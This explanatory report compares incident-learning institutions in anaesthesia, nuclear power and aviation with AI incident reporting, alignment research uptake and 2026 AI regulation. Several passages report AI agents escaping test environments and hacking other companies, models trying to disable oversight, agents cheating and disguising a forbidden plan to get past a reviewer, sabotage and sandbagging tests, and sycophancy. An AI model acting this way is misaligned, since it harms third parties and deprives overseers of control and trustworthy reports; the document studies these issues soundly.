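Danish researchers tested the pulse oximeter in a trial of 20,802 surgical patients, published in 1993. Anaesthetists who had the device noticed far more episodes of low oxygen than those without it, but their patients died or had complications about as often. Even a trial this large could easily have missed a benefit. If the device prevented one catastrophe in every 10,000 operations, the roughly 10,000 patients without it would have had about one extra catastrophe on average, too few to distinguish from chance.

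Researchers also disagree about how much safer anaesthesia became. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that deaths had fallen from about two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to one per 200,000 or 300,000. Three years later, the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse put the rate at about one in 13,000 in the hospitals he studied. Part of the difference comes from which deaths researchers attribute to the anaesthetic, since many patients who die after surgery were already very ill.

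The 72% figure for preventable cases is probably too high, because the reviewers knew how each case had ended. Caplan's group demonstrated this bias in 1991 by giving anaesthetists identical case histories with different outcomes. Far fewer approved of the care when the injury was permanent. Claims about breathing tubes misplaced in the gullet nearly disappeared, which is more convincing evidence that monitoring helped, because a capnograph detects that mistake.

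### The warning before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped through it. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. The operators could not see the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in a connected tank called the pressurizer. As the pressure dropped, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and turned the pumps off, as they had been trained to do.

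About 20 minutes later, the shift supervisor worked out where the water was going and closed a second valve, which stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage.

Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, realised that other operators would make the same mistake. The engineer and blogger Jack Devanney describes what happened to their warnings. In November 1977 Joe Kelly suggested telling the company's customers. A colleague in the department that wrote operators' instructions replied that the operators had done the right thing. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who led the work on emergency cooling, wrote a stronger memo, warning that at full power the fuel would probably have been left uncovered and proposing new wording for the instructions. The manager who had to settle the matter later testified that he thought it raised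 "rather routine issues". He passed it to a member of his staff, and no new instructions went out.

Thirteen months after Dunn's memo, on 28 March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the controls had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They turned off the emergency pumps. This reactor was running at nearly full power, and much of its core melted. Very little radiation reached the public, but early estimates put the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

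Other people had known about the hazard. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, had calculated that a small leak at the top of the pressurizer could mislead operators in this way. James Creswell, an inspector for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), pestered his superiors about Davis-Besse, then flew to Washington at his own expense and told two of the commissioners less than a week before the accident.

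The plant's owner was also badly prepared to receive a warning. People without nuclear training screened reports of incidents at other plants, and a report could take months to reach the training department. Operators got one two-hour class a year on what had gone wrong elsewhere. A memo from Babcock & Wilcox would therefore have had to come as a clear change to the operating instructions, which is what Dunn had proposed.

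### Inspection by rivals

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which its member companies fund. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the utilities recognised that the actions of any one of them affected them all. Another meltdown might have led the public or the government to close every plant in the country. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as self-regulation through peer review, and notes that the utilities gave INPO "ample authority" to press individual members to change.

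INPO collects incident reports from its members. Its staff pick out the important ones, find the causes and send every plant a list of recommended actions. If INPO had existed in 1977, its staff would have had a good chance of noticing the incident at Davis-Besse, and it would have been their job to warn all the other plants.

INPO also checks whether plants have acted on the warnings. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at a site. The team watches operators at work, compares the plant with INPO's standards and looks for earlier recommendations the plant hasn't carried out. It presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5. The chief executives meet every year and learn how their plants compare, which embarrasses anyone who runs a poor plant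 in front of the few people who run similar ones.

INPO's ratings also affect insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage in the United States", according to the rating agency AM Best, quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). The insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would therefore have trouble insuring a plant worth billions of dollars.

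This pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but conditions improved too slowly. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, blaming senior management, and the company's two top executives soon left. The letter probably would not have had this effect if the regulator had not already closed the plant.

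American nuclear plants now run much more reliably. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, and by 2000 they produced about 88%. The typical reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year to none. Fewer shutdowns improve safety because each one puts demands on the cooling system, as at Three Mile Island. But fewer shutdowns also earn the owner more money, so utilities would have wanted to reduce them anyway.

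INPO's Jeff Place calls the industry's improvement "pretty remarkable" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), but gives utility staff most of the credit. The NRC also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and experienced companies bought plants from weaker ones. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say by how much, because every American nuclear utility joined it and researchers have no similar plants outside it to compare.

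### Cleared for approach

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. The controller told the crew that they were "cleared for approach". They took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, the lowest altitude on that part of their chart, but this altitude was safe only closer to the airport. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. The pilots' association AOPA says flight instructors still drill their students on what "cleared for approach" means.

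Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had just started a programme that encouraged its crews to report safety problems anonymously. The crew reported the confusing chart, United warned its other pilots, and somebody notified the FAA. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) explains that there was no generally accepted way to warn everybody else quickly. TWA's pilots faced an access barrier, because they never heard about United's incident, and a meaning barrier, because they and the controllers understood the same three words differently.

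The FAA announced a national reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run the programme. NASA was a respected aviation research agency with no power to punish pilots. It began operating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 with FAA funding.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using NASA's reporting system in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He was flying near a busy Californian airport when another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter the airport's airspace, but the instruction was to stay out. He briefly flew through a corner of the airspace, nothing happened, and he then sent NASA a report.

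Experienced pilots and controllers read each report and may telephone the author with questions. They then remove the author's name and other identifying details. NASA returns the part of the form with the name on it, which the pilot keeps as proof of having reported. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. A typical alert from 1996 concerned an ambiguous taxiway sign at an airport in Louisiana. Reports then go into a database that anyone can search, and some appear in a monthly bulletin called *CALLBACK*.

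In return, the pilot gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot:

- broke the rule by accident and committed no crime;
- reported it to NASA within ten days;
- has not broken the rules in the past five years.

The immunity that the FAA gives pilots who report honest mistakes does not cover accidents or protect against lawsuits. The FAA gives up little by offering it, because it probably has no great need to punish these pilots.

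In its first 20 years, the system received more than 338,000 reports without revealing who wrote any of them, and NASA issued more than 2,500 alerts, about one for every 135 reports. NASA wrote that the system had saved lives "without any doubt", which is plausible but hard to prove. Flying became much safer, but the system may not be the only reason, because the crash of Flight 514 also prompted calls for better terrain warning systems and changes in air traffic control (Werfelman, 2024). The best evidence for the system is that people kept using it, since pilots would probably have stopped sending reports if any of them had got into trouble for it.

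### Four differences

The three institutions overcame the access barrier in similar ways, by persuading people to reveal information in private and then passing on the lessons. They differ more in what happens after they share those lessons.

| | Closed Claims Project | INPO | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The anaesthetists' society; reviewers volunteer | Member utilities | The FAA |
| Who sees the data | Reviewers read the files; anyone can read the published findings | Members and, for some reports, the regulator | NASA staff see names; anyone can search the anonymous reports |
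| What protects the source | The claim is over, and the form omits names | Reports and ratings are confidential | NASA removes names, and the FAA waives penalties |
| What compels action | Professional standards and insurers | Other chief executives, premiums and the regulator | Nothing, unless the FAA, an airline or an airport acts |

INPO has the most power over its members and tells the public the least. The secrecy is partly deliberate, because a plant manager is more likely to be frank with inspectors if a newspaper will not print the result, and other chief executives can be harsher in private. But people who live near a poorly run plant cannot find out its rating. In the 1980s a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader asked the NRC for INPO's incident reports. The NRC refused, and in 1992 a federal appeals court agreed that it could keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily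 and did not normally publish them.

The ASRS works in the opposite way, since anyone can read its lessons but nobody has to follow them. This is adequate when an airport only has to repaint a sign, but it works less well when the remedy would cost a manufacturer a lot of money.

### What the institutions missed

Voluntary reports cannot measure how often something happens. NASA received 2,568 reports in March 1996, 1,815 of them (71%) from airline pilots. Only 33 came from people outside flying and air traffic control, including cabin crew, mechanics and military staff. Mechanics surely made or noticed more mistakes than that. NASA was trying to recruit more of them, but the immunity offered for reporting appeals most to people who worry about losing a licence, and pilots were already used to the system. The Closed Claims Project has a similar gap, because many injured patients never sue.

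Even a warning that reaches the right people may not change what they do. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner layer of stainless steel still held back the pressure. The NRC had warned every plant of this type about acid corrosion in 1988, and INPO had been inspecting the site for two decades. The owner had access to the knowledge but too little incentive to act on it, and had put off a proper inspection of the lid while keeping the reactor running.

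On the Boeing 737 MAX, safety knowledge also failed to pass from one crew to the next. Boeing had installed software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, based on one sensor at a time, and had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. On 28 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX failed, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew identify the switches that stopped it, and they landed safely. Their report to the mechanics left out the most important symptoms. The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft, faced the same failure without knowing about the switches, and crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

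What happened between United and TWA happened again between two Lion Air crews, in less than a day and within one airline. ASRS is an American system and could not have helped them in so short a time. But it received warnings before the second crash. In November 2018, after Boeing had told airlines about the software, an American captain reported to ASRS that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Other pilots reported that the aircraft's nose had dropped unexpectedly, but the new software was probably not the cause, because it worked only with the autopilot off and theirs was on.

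The FAA already knew about the danger without these reports. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the failure and judged this enough until Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

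ASRS relies on reports from the people who use the equipment. It works well when pilots can see the problem, such as a badly drawn chart. Pilots could not report a Boeing feature they had never heard of. The Boeing engineers who knew about it would have gained no immunity by reporting it to NASA, and they might have lost their jobs. AI developers are in a similar position to Boeing, because users see only a model's answers, while the company knows how it trained the model and what its tests found.

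### AI incident databases

In 2018 Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, because aviation and nuclear power collected reports of their failures and AI companies did not. The database helped to inspire a common reporting framework at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. But in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor admits that companies and governments have not contributed incidents as he had hoped. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) argues that existing databases, which cannot offer contributors legal protection, mostly collect incidents that the media have already reported.

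This is a serious difference from ASRS, whose most useful reports describe events that no journalist would notice. Journalists may report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice to a teenager, but they are unlikely to hear that a developer found a fault in its monitoring software the day before a release.

McGregor blames the fear of lawsuits. A company that writes an honest account of how its model hurt someone may have to hand it to the victim's lawyers. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This process resembles the review that General Motors introduced after the ignition switch scandal. It would help the company's own engineers but not engineers elsewhere, and a company could also use it to hide what it knew from people it had injured.

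Commentators disagree about whether reporting increases legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer says that reporting could lead to litigation and that a narrower scheme for critical incidents would be better. A representative of The Future Society, a policy organisation, replies that a company which took part and acted on what it learned would have evidence that it had behaved reasonably. This is a fair point about companies that fix their problems, but if a company reported a hazard and then ignored it, the report would be evidence against the company.

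### Reporting schemes proposed in 2026

The closest copy of ASRS is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft scheme for security incidents that the Open Secure AI Alliance published in August 2026. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example of what the alliance wants. Members would report incidents and near misses confidentially, a neutral body would look for common causes, and everyone would get practical advice such as tests and detection rules.

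According to Cybersecurity Dive, SAFE would also give members 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to legal and security limits. The proposal followed incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked other companies. One of the victims, Hugging Face, helped write the draft. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance, so the scheme would start without two of the companies whose reports would be most valuable.

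Accascina supports SAFE but points out in CircleID that it has no equivalent of NASA, since the participating organisations would run it and governments could only observe. He also wants the lessons to be public by default, as they are in aviation, because people outside the alliance build AI systems. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, commented on the article that pilots report because they get immunity, and that lawmakers are unlikely to offer the same to AI companies.

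Offering immunity would also mean giving up more in AI than in aviation. The FAA gives up only a fine or a suspension, and an injured person can still sue the airline. A similar offer to AI companies could cover regulators' penalties for honest mistakes that they report promptly. If it also blocked lawsuits, victims would lose the chance to win compensation. The Closed Claims Project avoided this problem by waiting until the lawsuits were over, but none of the AI schemes does this. An insurer that covers AI companies could likewise let researchers read its closed files, but the lessons would arrive years after the harm, when the company might already have replaced the model.

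Another project addresses the problem United's pilots had in 1974, when their warning reached only some of the people who needed it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) note in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a trick which defeats one model's safeguards will often defeat another's, but that a person who finds one has to report it separately to each company. They compared 12 existing reporting systems, which asked for different information and did not share reports with each other. Their own system, FLARE-AI, takes one report, with as few as six required answers, and prepares it for every developer and database it concerns. In July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

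The EU's AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, now require companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. According to McGregor, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "hazard", "accident" and "safety incident" and prepare for federal reporting. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary federal hub that borrows from ASRS and from the public list of software vulnerabilities. Incidents are harder to define for AI than for aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) explains that general-purpose models can cause many kinds of harm in many settings, and may develop unexpected abilities after release that create new types of incident.

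These schemes mostly copy how aviation collects reports. None has INPO's means of making members act on the reports, such as inspectors from rival companies who return to check, or an insurer that charges more for a bad rating. A developer could join SAFE, read that another company's agent had escaped through a badly configured test environment, and leave its own test environment unchanged.

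## How alignment research reaches AI developers and regulators today

Alignment researchers try to find dangerous behaviour in a model before it hurts anyone, and to train the model not to behave that way. Developers may adopt their findings by copying a published method, by hiring or talking to the researchers, or because a law requires it. Some companies have also begun using AI models to do the research itself, which could shorten the time between publishing a finding and applying it in a trained model.

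### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Learning from human feedback is the clearest example of alignment research that became standard practice. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices.

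A preference model learned to score clips from the person's choices between them, and the robot practised whatever the model scored highly. The difference between two clips' scores determined the predicted chance that the person would prefer the first. If the scores were 2 and 1, that chance would be e² ÷ (e² + e), or about 73%.

OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This gave the company a commercial reason to use the method, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, trained the same way. Other developers followed. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbot in 2023, according to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

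The method took a little over five years to get from a simulated robot to a mass-market product. It moved unusually easily because some of its inventors worked for the company that first sold it and customers liked the result. A finding that makes a product safer but less pleasant to use has no such advantage. Training on approval can also make a model worse, as the GPT-4o update showed.

### A test that spread and a recipe that did not

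Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing AI models, in October 2025. One AI model plays the user in a multi-turn conversation and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and another grades the tested model's replies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already used an early version to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes alignment tests on that model and two others from Anthropic, one before its release. Each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company, where it had chances to sabotage the next generation of models.

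By August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic were using Petri to compare versions of Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model. Petri probably spread quickly because it saves staff from writing and reading thousands of test conversations, and because a company can run it without changing its product. Anthropic's own use of Petri is weak evidence that companies adopt methods from outsiders, but the institute is a separate organisation, so its use is better evidence.

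The same work by Chen and colleagues describes a training recipe that did not reach a product. They asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 by writing training examples. It tried more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score on a Petri audit and a perfect score. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released went through the company's full alignment training instead, which closed 72% of the gap.

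Anthropic had good reasons to prefer its usual training. That training scored higher, and nobody had checked whether the improvement from the 2,400 examples would survive further training on other tasks. This was a fit barrier that more research might remove.

### Who works with whom

Published papers leave out much of what researchers know, such as which experiments failed. Researchers pass some of this knowledge to the people they work with, and co-authorship is a rough measure of who works together.

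Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to study two groups who both want AI to do less harm. Researchers in AI safety, which includes most alignment research, study problems such as deceptive models and loss of control, while researchers in AI ethics study present harms such as bias and a lack of accountability. Roytburg and Miller narrowed 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 by searching for 216 keywords and having a language model discard irrelevant papers. They used the keywords to label each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed, then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

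Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics, but this figure appears to leave out authors with a mixed record, who make up 51% of the network. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side. For every 1,000 links between two safety researchers, these percentages imply about 361 links between the two sides and 773 between two ethics researchers. That puts 1,773 of 2,134 links within one side, which gives 83.1% without counting any authors with a mixed record.

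Specialists are still separated, since more of their links stay within one side than the roughly half expected if they chose each other at random. But half of the regular authors had published on both subjects, or at least used keywords from both.

The second main result is weaker. According to the abstract, 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the links between the two fields. The results section instead reports that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The concentration therefore comes almost entirely from a few people who write papers with many others, and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

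The study leaves out journals, drafts posted online and companies' technical reports, where much alignment research appears. It also cannot detect researchers who read the other field's work without joining that field, or product teams that use findings from either. It does suggest a risk for developers who hire from only one field. For example, a team of safety specialists might never have heard why lawyers object to the four-fifths rule.

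### Safety staff inside a company

A company's safety staff are often its closest link to outside research. OpenAI broke up its seven-person mission alignment team and moved the staff to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI later disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of new models. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that the company's heads of safety and ethics announced in the same week in August that they were leaving. Moving specialists into product teams can spread their knowledge, but it can also leave nobody responsible for raising objections.

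In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was involved.

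Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

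Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the policy. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a real confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. The three said they feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Their former colleagues now have a reason to tell evaluators less unless OpenAI makes clear what they may share, whereas pilots who report a mistake to NASA know the terms in advance.

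Companies can also exchange findings by formal agreement, which puts less of the risk on individual staff. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of research, lists a pilot exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Both companies then published their results.

### Experts' judgement of research proposals

No developer can pursue every idea in alignment research, so somebody has to choose among them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often experts agree on which of two proposals is better and whether AI models can predict the experts' choice.

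An AI model wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments in answer to 45 questions. Four safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, drawn from a group of ten with six months to four years of experience. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only scores that researchers had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about. For the final test, they also required a gap of at least two points between the two proposals and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated agreement at 77%. The 77% figure therefore applies to relatively easy choices by researchers who felt confident.

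Baig and colleagues also analysed why the researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. More often, they disagreed about how AI models would behave or how a technique would generalise (23%), or they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently (21%). An experiment might settle a disagreement about what a technique will do, but the researchers were still deciding which experiments to run.

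The best AI model tested, Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and the others did about as well as chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% when the two proposals answered different questions, because models tended to overrate a proposal that answered its question directly. The gap between models and experts may therefore be fairly easy to narrow.

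However, matching the experts would not show that a model had good judgement. If two researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 77% agreement would mean each chose the better proposal about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). But alignment researchers read the same papers and share many assumptions, so they could agree and both be wrong. A company that trained a model to match their choices would also teach it their mistakes, and would have no independent way to notice them.

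Models also fall short of researchers when they write the proposals themselves. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four other areas of computing with the papers that researchers later published in those areas. The models often found the right general direction but were worse at turning it into a specific approach.

### Automated researchers and measurable failures

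Chen and colleagues studied a part of alignment research in which progress is easy to score. They chose ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception, that had public benchmarks. For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received a score. The agents could see and build on each other's results.

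Each benchmark measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The score was the geometric mean of these shares across several benchmarks. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40% (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1), compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that failed to improve one benchmark would score zero. This scoring discouraged the agents from improving one test at the expense of the others.

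The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

They also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with about $150 for a researcher.

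The agents also put published research to use effectively. Of the methods they tried against sycophancy, 98% followed an approach from a 2023 paper on synthetic training data. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the best sycophancy method closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though they ran each version only once. So an agent can find a published method and train a model with it within hours, even if nobody at the company has read the paper.

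### What a company could safely hand over

These results support letting AI agents search for a fix once people have defined the failure and built good tests for it. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, with humans refining the best methods afterwards. The agents could not have prevented the GPT-4o update by themselves, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and so no score for them to improve.

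Agents need monitoring even on measurable tasks. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in some they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. None of these became a reported result, although the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred code changes, written in dense jargon. Researchers who read through them often misunderstood what the agents had done.

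Handing AI agents research that nobody can score is riskier. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that it could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases" even if the AI is not trying to sabotage anything. An agent might make an honest mistake in arguing that a model is safe, and a human reviewer might miss it because they share the assumption behind it. The low agreement in *TASTE* makes this worry more credible, because reviewers who cannot agree on which experiment is worth running may also struggle to agree on whether a long safety argument is sound.

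### What the rules require

Lawmakers can make companies act on a finding even when doing so costs them money. Three sets of rules now apply to the largest AI developers.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 13 independent experts, who consulted more than 1,000 stakeholders | A bill by state senator Scott Wiener, informed by an expert group's report | The White House published it and six companies signed it |
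| Who is covered | Safety chapter: signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Developers of the largest models; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX |
| Legal force | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act | Binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Voluntary |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | An external auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 |

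The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A signatory with such a model must assess four risks, including loss of human control over the model. Before releasing the model, the signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains, much like a safety case, why the remaining risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

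SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessment of those risks.

The EU code and SB 53 both contain requirements based directly on alignment research. The EU code requires companies to guard against a model that deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

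These ideas reached the law quickly. The safety organisation Apollo Research reported in December 2024 that several models had tried to disable their oversight in experiments, and California's governor signed SB 53 less than ten months later. The expert report behind SB 53 cited growing evidence that models scheme and exploit loopholes in their training. The ideas seem to have reached lawmakers through people as much as through papers. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and chair of the International AI Safety Report, led one of the groups that wrote the EU code, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair.

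Alignment researchers and lawyers could still read the wording differently. Researchers often say that a model "deceives" when it causes a false belief that helps it reach a goal, whether or not it intends anything in the human sense. A company's lawyer might argue that deception requires intent and that the incident was an ordinary malfunction. The company is also usually the only one that could detect such an incident.

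SB 53 protects certain safety employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a serious danger. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, so it would not clearly protect an employee who took the same concern to METR, even if the company had hired METR to investigate.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

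The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

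These commitments cover organisation and do not name any behaviour that alignment researchers have found. The auditors will also arrive up to a month before the standards they might audit against, which are the company's own. Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish. An auditor with good access could still find serious problems, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, but a company could legally ignore the findings.

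### Smaller developers and companies that only deploy models

Most companies that build or use AI fall outside these rules. SB 53 applies only to developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. A firm that adapts someone else's model rarely becomes responsible for it under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold for responsibility at a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most adaptations use a tiny fraction of that.

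Published methods reach smaller developers more easily. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI released its Tülu 3 training recipe with about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so others can copy the whole process. Chen and colleagues also published their code and benchmarks. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960, plus the cost of renting processors to train the models. A small company could afford this, but it would also need an employee who can tell whether the agents cheated.

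Smaller developers have adopted preference training more readily than tests for its side effects. Yang and colleagues found a lot of sycophancy in small models from the Allen Institute and Hugging Face, all of which had gone through preference training. Both organisations are unusually close to research, so an ordinary start-up probably does no better.

Less evidence is available about companies that only deploy models. They usually cannot retrain the model and depend on what the supplier tells them. The AI Act requires suppliers to explain a general-purpose model's abilities and limits to firms that build products on it, and the large developers publish test results with each release. But general test results may not cover a deployer's particular use. A clinic might read that its chatbot's model is less sycophantic than the last one and still not know whether it would agree to a double dose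 if a patient insisted. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires the clinic to find this out.
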